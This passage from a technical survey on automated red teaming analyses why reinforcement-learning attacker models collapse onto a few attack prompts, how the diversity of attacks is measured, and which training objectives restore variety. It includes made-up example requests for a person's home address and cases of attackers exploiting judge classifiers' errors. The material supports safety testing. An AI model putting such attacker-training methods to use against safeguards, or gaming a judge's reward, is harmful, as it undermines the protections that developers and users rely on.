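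Reward training can also favor an attack simply because there are many ways to write it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which an agent could reach two equally rewarded endpoints, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained with GRPO reached both endpoints early in training but ended up choosing the one with 35 paths nearly every time, despite a bonus for random choices. By the same logic, an attack that works in dozens of phrasings would tend to crowd out one that needs exact wording, even if both reveal equally serious failures.

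### The optimum under a KL penalty

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which charges the attacker for moving away from a reference model. To see what it protects, it helps to work out which attacker would score best if training worked perfectly. The objective is to maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p_ref(x)],

where Σ means the sum over all prompts, p_ref is the reference model, and the probabilities p(x) must add up to 1. A standard method adds a constant λ to enforce that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

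r(x) − β ln [p(x) / p_ref(x)] − β + λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives ln p(x) = ln p_ref(x) + r(x)/β + a constant that is the same for every prompt. Taking exponentials gives

p(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best attacker is therefore the reference model with each prompt's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It is also the only best attacker. Dymetman's version of the derivation shows that any other distribution scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from this one.

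Z cancels when comparing two prompts:

p(x₁) / p(x₂) = [p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂)] × exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)] / β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make this optimum itself narrow, regardless of the training algorithm.

If the reference model is equally likely to write two prompts with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the optimal attacker is e^(0.1/β) times as likely to write the higher-reward prompt as the other. That is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1, 148 times at β = 0.02, and 10⁴³ times at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a weak penalty. A tester would want to know about both prompts. The steep reward curve used for the Gopher attacker would have widened such gaps in reward, which may help explain why the attacker kept generating questions about being invisible.

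The best prompt's share of the probability also depends on the number of alternatives. If a thousand prompts have a reward of 0.8, one has a reward of 0.9, and all start out equally likely, the best prompt gets only 13% of the probability at β = 0.02. Halving β to 0.01 raises its share to 96%, so a modest change in the penalty can turn a varied attacker into a repetitive one.

When two prompts earn equal rewards, the exponential term is exp(0), or 1, at every value of β. If the reference model writes one of them 100 times as often as the other, a perfectly trained attacker does too, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that. If these are the only prompts that work, the attacker writes the rare one about once in 101 successes, and a tester would need about 300 successes for a 95% chance of seeing it. The two would be equally likely if the rare prompt earned an extra reward of β × ln 100,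 which is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.09 at β = 0.02. GX-Chen and colleagues use this relation to raise the rewards of good outputs that the reference model seldom produces.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as β approaches zero. This is the reference model with its failures removed and the relative odds of its successes unchanged. A tester could get the same mix of attacks by running the untrained attacker and keeping whatever works. Perfect training would therefore save a lot of computing, but rare attacks would remain just as rare among the successes.

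How weak the penalty has to be depends on the target. If each prompt either always works or never does, and a share s of the reference model's prompts work, the success rate at the optimum is

s × exp(1/β) / [1 − s + s × exp(1/β)].

To reach a 90% success rate, β has to be about 0.18 if the starting rate is 3.7%, as it was against Gopher, and about 0.10 if the starting rate is 0.05%. A developer who wants the same success rate against a better-defended target must therefore accept a weaker penalty. A weaker penalty magnifies any differences in reward, so training against the hardest targets to break is also likely to produce the most repetitive attackers.

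### What the penalty prevents

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, offer a proof that it does. They trained one model to insert subtle errors into steps of maths solutions and another to catch them. The first model scored 1 if the checker accepted its error, 0 if the checker caught it, and −1 if the step was actually correct. Both models had a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over more outputs.

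In their proof, Juneja and colleagues conclude from the formula for the optimum that the model writing the errors can't collapse onto a few outputs. The reference model gives every output some probability, and an exponential is never zero, so the optimal model also gives every output some probability.

Giving every prompt a probability above zero doesn't ensure that an attacker's prompts will be varied. An attacker that favours one prompt over another by 10⁴³ to 1 still gives the second a probability above zero, but in practice will never write it. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the best outputs as the penalty weakens. When they removed the entropy bonus, the accuracy of a maths model that relied on the checker fell from 85.2% to 80.9%. This is good evidence that the bonus improved the checker, but it doesn't measure how varied the errors were.

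A small experiment supports the penalty more directly. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) used 100 possible actions in four blocks and rewarded two of the blocks equally. GRPO with a KL penalty ended up covering both rewarded blocks at every penalty strength they tried. The setup favoured this result because the rewards were equal, each block held a quarter of the actions, and the starting model already covered all four blocks. But when they used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to find paths through graphs, its solutions had relatively little variety.

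Sinha and colleagues take the opposite view, that expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only counteracts it. They state that their equation for the growing ratio holds with or without KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and their proof contains no penalty term. The penalty would increase as A's lead over B grew, and at the optimum the two equally good attacks would return to their starting odds of 2 to 1. So the proof doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable under a penalty. Their more practical point, that the penalty needs careful tuning, is consistent with the formula.

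Dymetman shows how the penalty can fail even when all successes earn the same reward. The experiment uses the 27 possible sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence succeeds if its last symbol equals its first, as in nine of the 27. The starting model succeeded about 35% of the time. The trained model could use the middle symbol, but not the first, when choosing the last. Dymetman computed every probability and gradient exactly, so sampling error played no part.

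The table shows the results of training at different penalty strengths. Entropy was about 3.1 before training. The filtered model, which keeps all nine successes at their starting odds, has an entropy of about 2.0.

| β | Entropy after training | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
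| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The pattern held for eight random starting models. At β = 0.02, their success rate averaged 99.6% and their entropy averaged 0.23.

According to Dymetman, this happens because the trained model can't represent the filtered model. To produce all nine successes at the right odds, it would have to remember the first symbol. The closest match it can represent, by one measure, succeeds only about 39% of the time. A weak penalty makes success count for much more than closeness to the starting model, so training reduces variety to raise the success rate. Language models are far more flexible, but they plausibly face a similar trade-off, because learning one reliable attack may be much easier than learning exactly which of a thousand attacks suits each goal.

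The handicap can't explain the whole collapse, however. The model could succeed every time by producing only 000, 111 and 222, copying each symbol from the one before. That would also incur a smaller penalty than producing 000 alone. If all 27 sequences started out equally likely, the divergence would be ln 9, or 2.2, for the three sequences and ln 27, or 3.3, for the single one. Narrowing from three sequences to one therefore made the objective worse than it could have been, so it must have resulted from the path that training took.

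Dymetman reports the same problem even in a model that could represent the filtered model. Training it with a weak penalty from the start led to collapse, because the strong early push towards success concentrated its outputs on very few sequences. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse. This suggests a developer could keep more variety by weakening the penalty gradually, though the evidence comes from a model with 27 possible outputs.

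The KL penalty can preserve variety only if the working attacks have rewards that differ little relative to β, the reference model already writes each of them reasonably often, and training gets near the optimum. The penalty never rules out an attack completely, as Juneja and colleagues say, but their critics are right that an attacker can still end up repeating itself.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

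Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides an outcome's reward by the probability that the model produces it. This is meant to remove the advantage that common outcomes get from being common. In the GRPO version, the trainer estimates that probability from the outcome's share of the current group. A minimum value for the share keeps rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

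Suppose that in a group of 16 prompts, eight succeed by one attack, two succeed by another, and six fail. Under ordinary GRPO, every success has an advantage of about 0.77, so the common attack gets four times as much reinforcement in total. Scaling divides the reward for each success by the share of the group that succeeded by the same attack. Each success by the common attack then gets a reward of 1/0.5, or 2, and each success by the rare one gets 1/0.125, or 8, so the rewards for each attack total 16. The group's average reward is 2, which gives the common attack an advantage of 0, the rare one about 2.4, and the failures about −0.8. Training therefore reinforces the rare attack and neither reinforces nor discourages the common one.

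In the simple model with adjustable scores, the method changes the score of an outcome with reward r and probability p at the rate r − p × R, where R is the sum of all outcomes' rewards. The scores stop changing when p = r/R, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two attacks with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 would then have probabilities of 53% and 47%, instead of odds of 148 to 1. Two equally good attacks would end up equally likely even if one started 100 times as common. GFlowNets, a separate family of training methods, aim for the same proportions.

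The team tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, all of them known. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer and a KL penalty towards the original model. The table shows the share of valid answers that the trained models produced within the same number of samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
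|---|---|---|
| Causes that fit a set of observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit a set of examples | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains show that a KL penalty alone left most valid answers unfound. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of the missing variety GRPO removed and how much the model never had. On the first puzzle, results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and minimum share, and larger groups weren't consistently better.

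The method is harder to apply to attacks than to these puzzles because a program can check whether two puzzle answers are the same, but an attacker can word one trick in many ways. If the trainer treats every wording as a separate outcome, each prompt in a group of 16 has a share of 1/16, and every successful prompt gets a reward of 16. GRPO then rescales the rewards within the group, which cancels the factor of 16. The trainer therefore has to recognise when two prompts use the same attack.

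An attacker trained to choose attacks in proportion to their reward can also try weak attacks too often. If ten attacks earn 0.9 each and a thousand useless variations earn 0.01 each for partial replies, the ten good attacks would get only 47% of the attempts.

### Successes that training never samples

Scaling can't help an attack that never appears in a batch. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an update changes the model without including any example of a rare kind of success. Let μ be the chance that an attempt succeeds at all, τ the chance that it succeeds in the rare way, and N the group size. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures, as GRPO needs in order to learn, but not the rare kind of success, is

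(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is missing. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt succeeds in a common way and those in which every attempt fails. For an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time, and in the rare way 0.5% of the time, the formula gives:

| Group size | Chance of learning without seeing the rare attack |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
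| 8 | 53% |
| 16 | 74% |
| 32 | 82% |
| 256 | 28% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% |

The attacker seldom learns anything from very small groups, so they do little to narrow its range of attacks. Very large groups usually include the rare attack. Groups of 16 or 32 are large enough to reinforce the common attacks regularly but too small to include the rare one.

Plyusov and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most correct actions lost probability to a few other correct ones. With 131,072 samples per group, nearly all of them kept their share. These sizes depend on the starting probabilities and don't carry over to language models, but the team found a similar effect in one. Training it with groups of eight instead of two improved its accuracy on a single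 attempt at competition maths problems, but reduced the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

One proposed remedy is to learn less from groups of attempts that already succeed often. It multiplies each advantage by (1 − the group's success rate)^γ, where γ sets the strength of the effect. At γ = 1, a group in which 14 of 16 attempts succeed gets a weight of 0.125, and a group with two successes gets 0.875. With groups of eight, this raised the share of maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, with no extra sampling. The weighting slows the rate at which common successes crowd out rare ones, but it can't reinforce a success that was never sampled.

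Poor exploration and a narrow optimum therefore need different remedies. Larger groups or a better search can find an attack that training kept missing, but if the optimum favours one prompt by 148 to 1, perfect exploration would only help the attacker reach that optimum. Changing the rewards or strengthening the penalty can widen the optimum, but neither guarantees that the attacker will try a rare attack.

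A developer can partly tell why an attack disappeared during training by sampling from the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning and keeping the prompts that work. The developer can then rerun the attacks that the trained attacker no longer produces. If one earns clearly less reward than the surviving attacks, the objective probably pushed it out. If it earns just as much, the likelier causes are sampling or the path that training took. The test takes relatively few prompts against a target that fails as often as Gopher did, but against a well-defended one it can take thousands to find even a few working attacks, and many more to find the rare ones.

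## Measuring whether attacks really differ

A developer needs to decide when two prompts count as different attacks before they can tell whether an attacker's range of attacks has narrowed or a remedy has helped. Inverse probability scaling also depends on that decision. Researchers use several measures, which can give completely conflicting results for the same set of prompts.

### Word overlap

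The most common measure is Self-BLEU. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references:

Self-BLEU(V) = average of BLEU(t, all other prompts in V) over every prompt t in V.

A low Self-BLEU score means that the prompts share little wording. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports 1 − Self-BLEU, computed on single words only, as its main measure of variety to match earlier work on red teaming.

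A diversity score depends on which prompts are measured. A larger set gives each prompt more references to match, so it tends to look less varied. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore draws 100 random samples of equal size from each method's successful attacks and averages their scores. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also measures only successful attacks. If failed attacks counted, an attacker could repeat one successful attack and still look varied because its failures differed.

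The five made-up requests below all ask for a former boss's home address. The middle column gives the share of each request's words that appear in at least one of the other four.

| Request | Shared words | Harm category |
|---|---|---|
| Where does my old boss live? | 0 of 6 | Privacy |
| Give me a former manager's home address. | 1 of 7 | Privacy |
| Which house belongs to the woman who ran our team? | 2 of 10 | Privacy |
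| I want to send an ex-supervisor flowers at home; what goes on the label? | 4 of 14 | Privacy |
| Find the street and number for someone I used to work under. | 3 of 12 | Privacy |

The average share is about 18%, which gives a single-word diversity score of 0.82 out of 1, ignoring BLEU's adjustment for short texts. No two consecutive words occur in more than one request, so the set scores 100% on the measure in the Gopher table, the percentage of unique three-word sequences. A count by category gives only one, because all five requests belong to the same category.

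Overlap in wording can also make different attacks look alike. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) lists two prompts that both begin "Is it wrong to". A safety classifier puts the one about hurting people under violent crimes and the one about disliking someone of a different race under hate.

### Distance between meanings

An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

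cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance between prompts is a measure of variety.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different items. It puts the similarities between all n prompts into a table, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). It equals 1 if all the prompts are identical and n if no two have anything in common. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 queries each without examples. DeepSeek-V4's queries scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1, while a standard pool of only 175 seed instructions scored 20.0. The score depends on the embedding model, so 12 isn't a literal count, but the queries after the first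 few dozen evidently added very little variety.

Embeddings would probably place the five address requests close together, which is an improvement on counting words. But they reflect everything a sentence is about, including things unrelated to why an attack works. If an attacker uses the same role-play trick in requests about cars, medicines and tax returns, the embeddings will be far apart even though the prompts exploit a single weakness. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to both word overlap and embeddings in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, arguing that variety by these measures needn't mean variety in the kind of harm or the style of attack.

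### Categories and repaired targets

Wang and colleagues instead sort attacks into a grid. One side lists the 14 risk categories of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, such as privacy or hate, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play or slang. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a successful attack. This measure can detect repetition even when the wording changes. For example, Yun and colleagues show three differently worded prompts, produced by an earlier training method, that are all about finding out where somebody lives and so all fall under privacy.

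The grid can only show variety that its makers thought of. A failure that fits none of the categories isn't counted, and two unrelated weaknesses in the same cell are counted once. A cell can also be filled by a single attack that the judge wrongly marks as a success. This matters most for rare categories, where there may be no real success to compare it with.

A more direct test is to train the target to refuse one attacker's prompts, then try another attacker's prompts on it. If those still work, they exploit a weakness the first set missed. Yun and colleagues' attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained to refuse the earlier method's prompts, while the earlier method succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained to refuse theirs. This test comes closest to what a developer wants to know, which is whether a further set of attacks would be worth training on.

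But the result also depends on what the target learns when it is retrained on known attacks. If it learns to refuse almost everything, it will also resist very different attacks, and they will be wrongly counted as repeats. If it learns to refuse only the exact wording, a paraphrase of a known attack will still work and be counted as new. The test also requires a training run for each set of attacks, so outsiders who can't retrain the target can't use it.

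### The loop of R-Zero

Some of the clearest evidence on hidden repetition comes from models that write math practice problems. These problems don't involve harm, and a strong model can check whether two of them are really the same.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a question writer and a solver, and no problems or answers written by people. While the question writer trains, the solver stays fixed and answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the question earns

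1 − 2 × |p − ½|.

A question scores 1 if the solver's ten answers split evenly, 0.2 if nine of them match, and 0 if all ten match.

The trainer then penalizes repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU similarity, with a cut-off of about 0.5, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. Next, the question writer stays fixed and produces 8,000 questions. The solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree, and treats the most common answer as correct. Then the cycle starts again.

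This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on seven maths benchmarks by about 6.5 points in three rounds. Without the repetition penalty, the average was 3.3 points lower. In the fourth round, performance fell sharply. The share of the solver's majority answers that were correct, as graded by GPT-4o, had fallen from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds. Huang and colleagues doubted that this was the whole cause, because a smaller model began to decline while about 71% of its answers were still right. They also suspected a loss of variety.

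### Variety that is only local or only on the surface

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports two gaps in the penalty. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the question writer can repeat questions from the previous round without being penalized. It also compares wording, so an old calculation set in a new story counts as a new question.

GPT-4o compared each new question with its three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds. As R-Zero's training went on, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, while the repetition penalty fell. Both percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to lean towards "duplicate" and to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates. The rise is better evidence of repetition, since the instructions stayed the same throughout.

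The penalty can miss questions that are worded differently but solved the same way, as one of the paper's pairs shows. The first question is how many ways there are to paint 10 houses in a row with three colours so that no neighbours match. The second has 20 houses and 10 colours, and adds a mayor to the story. The answer to both is k × (k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ for n houses and k colours, so a solver that can already answer the first gains little from training on the second. Another example, three wordings of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS", is less convincing because two of them share a run of 13 words and have a BLEU score of about 0.63, so R-Zero would have grouped them.

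To compare the underlying calculations, R-Diverse has a coding model turn each question into a short program, with neutral variable names in place of apples or houses. An embedding model then compares the programs. A memory keeps the results from all earlier rounds, and a new question pays

½ × max(0, closest − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average − 0.25),

where "closest" is its similarity to the most similar earlier question and "average" is its mean similarity to all of them. The first part punishes copying a particular question, and the second punishes staying in familiar territory. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25.

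Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised the four-billion-parameter model's maths average from 42.6 to 52.6, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and fell back to 42.9. Removing the memory lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and returning to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1, so both the memory and the newer comparison method seem to have helped. The size of R-Diverse's advantage is less certain, because a rival team's version, rebuilt from the published description, beat R-Zero's best score by only 0.7 points.

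### Stagnation that word scores don't detect

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tracked several measures through five rounds of R-Zero. Nearly all the change came between the first and second rounds. With the four-billion-parameter models, the solver's average score on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86, past the 0.7 at which the filter discards a question as too easy. The Vendi score and epiplexity settled just as early. Epiplexity estimates how much a model can learn from a set of texts, based on how its predictions improve as it trains on them.

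Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, stayed flat throughout. The novelty rate, which is the share of questions whose embeddings lie more than a set distance from those of all questions in earlier rounds, also stayed flat. The other embedding measure disagreed with the novelty rate about the same questions, so switching from words to embeddings is not enough in itself.

One remedy for repeated templates, vocabulary dropout, blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the question writer's tokens in each batch, except for a few needed for formatting. A repeated template then keeps losing some of its words, and the question writer can't settle on fixed replacements because those may be blocked in the next batch.

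With eight-billion-parameter models and 25% of tokens blocked, the solver averaged 43.8 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 39.4 without dropout. With four-billion-parameter models, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. Some of these benchmarks are small and scores vary a lot between runs, so the one-point gain is weak evidence that dropout helps. A separate test supports the 4.4-point gain. Dineen and colleagues trained fresh solvers on only the questions whose answers an outside model confirmed. The solver trained on the dropout questions averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero questions.

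Dropout also halved Self-BLEU, as expected, since it forces a change of words. To check that the extra variety wasn't just nonsense, the team had GPT-4.1 mini pick out the well-posed questions. For the larger models, dropout raised the Vendi score by about 15 overall, 7.5 among well-posed questions, and 2.8 among those that also had a correct answer. The gain shrinks partly because the filtered sets are smaller, and fewer questions leave less room for variety. Even so, a good part of the measured variety may have come from questions that were useless to the solver.

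### Invalid questions and disguised repeats

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied both problems. They had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round for missing information, contradictions and similar faults. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Diverse's house-painting pair probably contains an invalid question too, because the mayor is supposed to give each of 20 houses a "unique" colour from a palette of 10.

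R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. The filter uses disagreement among the solver's answers as a sign of difficulty, but questions with no definite answer also cause disagreement. To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, the team trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first averaged 46.5 on the maths benchmarks and the second 49.9.

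The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol sort questions by the underlying exercise. In the fifth round, three types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero's BLEU method had split the largest into 22 groups. Suppose one type fills 40% of a batch and the maximum reward is 1. Each question of that type loses 0.4 if the trainer groups them all together, but a negligible 0.018 if it splits them into 22 equal groups.

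The R-Quest method first trains the solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. The solver then votes nine times on each new question, and the question writer loses reward if most of the votes reject it. To check for repetition, a fixed copy of the original model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the writer loses the reward if any of them is of the same type. If a share s of the other questions are of the same type, the chance of passing is about (1 − s)⁸. That is 43% for a type that makes up 10% of the batch and 6% for one that makes up 30%.

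The table compares the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 46.2 before training.

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions, round 5 | 39.5% | at least 94.5% |
| Share of the five most common types, round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Best maths average in five rounds | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Maths average, round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the training examples and graded the results, so some of the rise in validity may reflect its own standards. The maths scores don't have that problem, and by that measure invalid questions hurt the solver more than repeated ones did. Within five rounds, removing the validity check lowered the best average by 1.4 points, while removing the check for repeats lowered it by 0.6. The difference was larger over ten rounds, and only the version without the validity check collapsed.

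More variety wasn't always better either. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight reduced repetition further, but the solver did worse in every round. The R-Quest paper suggests that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver still needed.

### What carries over to attackers

Word-based penalties should have almost the same weakness with attackers as with question writers. An attacker that loses reward for repeated wording can reword its prompts just as easily, and R-Zero's results suggest that the penalty may fall while repetition grows. A developer would do better to judge variety with a measure that isn't part of the attacker's reward.

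R-Diverse's remedy is harder to transfer, because a program can express the solution to a maths problem but there is no such program for a role-play prompt. R-Diverse acknowledges that its measure may not suit subjects that are hard to formalise. R-Quest's comparison looks more adaptable, since one could ask a model whether two prompts rely on the same trick. But its tests of repetition covered only mathematics, where it is much clearer what makes two exercises the same.

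The validity check mostly doesn't carry over to probing prompts, which only need to cause a real failure. A practice problem needs a correct answer because the solver trains on that answer, and the problems in Ask-E needed one so that the two solvers could be graded. But if a muddled or contradictory message leads a chatbot to reveal someone's phone number, the failure is real. Users do send such messages, so filtering them out would hide failures that could happen in normal use.

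Red teaming can reward a false alarm from the judge, just as R-Zero can reward an invalid question. R-Zero's reward relies on disagreement and red teaming's on a flagged reply, but both signals can have other causes. R-Zero's results also suggest that filtering by the same signal used for the reward can make the problem worse, which is another reason to have other judges check an attacker's successes.

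When a model writes practice problems for a solver that is still learning, the solver's answers to one kind of question begin to agree as it masters that kind. The reward for that kind then falls, which pushes the question writer toward other kinds. R-Zero's question writer still became repetitive. Most attackers have even less pressure to change, because an attack that works on a fixed target keeps earning the same reward.

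## Training objectives that reward variety

Developers can push the attacker to vary its prompts while the target stays fixed by changing how they reward it. They can add a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones, or replace the goal of maximizing reward with one the attacker can't meet by repeating itself.

### Paying for novelty

In reinforcement learning, curiosity-driven exploration gives an agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to attackers. They kept the judge's score and the KL penalty and added three terms:

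reward = judge's score − β × KL − λ₁ × ln p(x) − λ₂ × overlap(x) − λ₃ × similarity(x)

p(x) is the probability the attacker assigns to its own prompt, and each λ sets the weight of a term. The term with ln p(x) is an entropy bonus. Overlap is the Self-BLEU score of the new prompt against every prompt the attacker has written so far in training, and similarity measures how close their embeddings are. The entropy bonus needs no record of earlier prompts, but an attacker can earn some of it by choosing randomly among the same ten prompts.

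The attacker was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters. Against weakly defended targets, it wrote much more varied prompts than an attacker trained by plain reinforcement learning, and its prompts drew toxic replies at least as often. Simpler methods did worse. No setting of the KL penalty gave both variety and success, and sampling more randomly from the attacker helped only a little. Rewarding variety in the target's replies also failed to produce varied prompts, because that reward doesn't favour prompts the attacker hasn't tried.

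Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with safety training, but the toxicity classifier seems to have misjudged some of the published examples. When one prompt asked about the model's best time playing college football, the model politely replied that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier rated this reply 51% likely to be toxic. Lee, Kim and colleagues later ran the novelty bonus against the same model in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (2025), with Llama Guard as the judge. The attacker found no high-reward prompt at any point in training. The 196 successes are therefore weak evidence that a novelty bonus can overcome safety training.

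### Why novelty fades

The similarity term also weakens as training goes on, as *DiveR-CT* shows. Suppose the record holds t prompts, and a prompt's average similarity to them is s. If the attacker writes that prompt again, the record now contains one perfect match, and the average rises by

(1 − s) / (t + 1).

With s = 0.2, repeating a prompt raises its average similarity by 0.008 when the record holds 99 prompts, but by only 0.000008 when it holds 99,999. An attacker that finds an unusual prompt after 10,000 others could therefore repeat it about 10,000 times before its average similarity reached 0.6. In the *DiveR-CT* experiments, prompts from attackers trained with the novelty bonus mostly drifted in a single direction through embedding space.

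Word overlap doesn't fade in this way. BLEU matches each word sequence with the earlier prompt that fits it best, so an exact repeat immediately gets the highest possible overlap. But a reworded repeat can have low overlap, and as more prompts are recorded, even a new attack shares more of its word sequences with earlier prompts.

A shorter record keeps the penalty for repetition large. When Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) reran the novelty bonus as a baseline for their own method, they compared each prompt only with those from the last 10 batches. But an old attack counts as new again once it drops out of the record. *DiveR-CT* keeps the whole record but averages over only the 16 most similar prompts in it. After about 16 repeats, a prompt's nearest neighbours are all copies of itself, so its novelty reward is close to the minimum.

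### Success as a pass mark

*DiveR-CT* also trains the attacker to maximise variety on condition that its average success score reaches a threshold, rather than to maximise the score itself. A tester gains little from a reply that the judge scores 0.96 instead of 0.83, but an attacker rewarded for a higher score will give up variety to get it. The trainer enforces the threshold with a weight on success that rises while the average is too low and falls once it is high enough. A second threshold keeps the prompts readable.

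The table compares attackers with similar success rates against a GPT-2 chatbot. Higher values mean more variety, and the last column is a rescaled Vendi score.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Novelty bonus | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.076 |
| *DiveR-CT*, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.110 |
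| Novelty bonus, less weight on success | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| *DiveR-CT*, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.123 |

Most of the gain in variety of meaning seems to come from the threshold. With the 0.7 threshold but similarity averaged over the whole record, the last column is 0.117, nearly as high as the full method's 0.123. Adding the 16 neighbours to the ordinary novelty bonus raised variety from 0.083 to 0.102 at a success rate near 48%, while the full method reached 0.128. So the fading signal did limit variety, but less than the pressure to maximise success did.

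The threshold applies to the attacker's average, not to each prompt. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the success rates were 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9%, which suggests that the attacker met each threshold by mixing clear successes with failures. A tester can therefore choose roughly how many failed attempts to accept in exchange for variety. Fixed weights don't give that control. When the target was Llama 2 or Llama 3, the success rate fell sharply for the novelty bonus with its usual weights, while *DiveR-CT* adjusted its weight automatically and kept the success rate at the set level.

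An attacker that pushes less hard for a high score from the judge also exploits the judge's errors less. *DiveR-CT* rescored the attacks with a classifier that was not used in training. The success rate of plain reinforcement learning dropped sharply, and *DiveR-CT* did better than the novelty bonus at every level of success. Its attacks still exploit some of the judge's errors. One published success against Llama 2 is a request to be sarcastic when calling 911. The model replied with a grumpy joke, which the classifier rated 76% likely to be toxic.

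### Withholding the reward

The reward for success can always outweigh an added bonus for novelty. If success is worth 1 and novelty at most 0.2, a repeated success still earns more than a new failure. A stricter method gives no reward for anything the attacker has already found. R-Quest applies this method to question writers within a batch, and the Frank–Wolfe penalty on earlier attackers' prompts is a milder version.

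Blocking depends on how well the test identifies repeats. A test that is too narrow lets paraphrases through, while one that is too broad keeps the attacker from improving an attack that nearly works, because no variation gets a reward. Blocking can also make rewards sparse again once an attacker has used up its known attacks.

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, use a softer block. Instead of adding success and novelty, they take the harmonic mean,

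H(a, b) = 2ab / (a + b),

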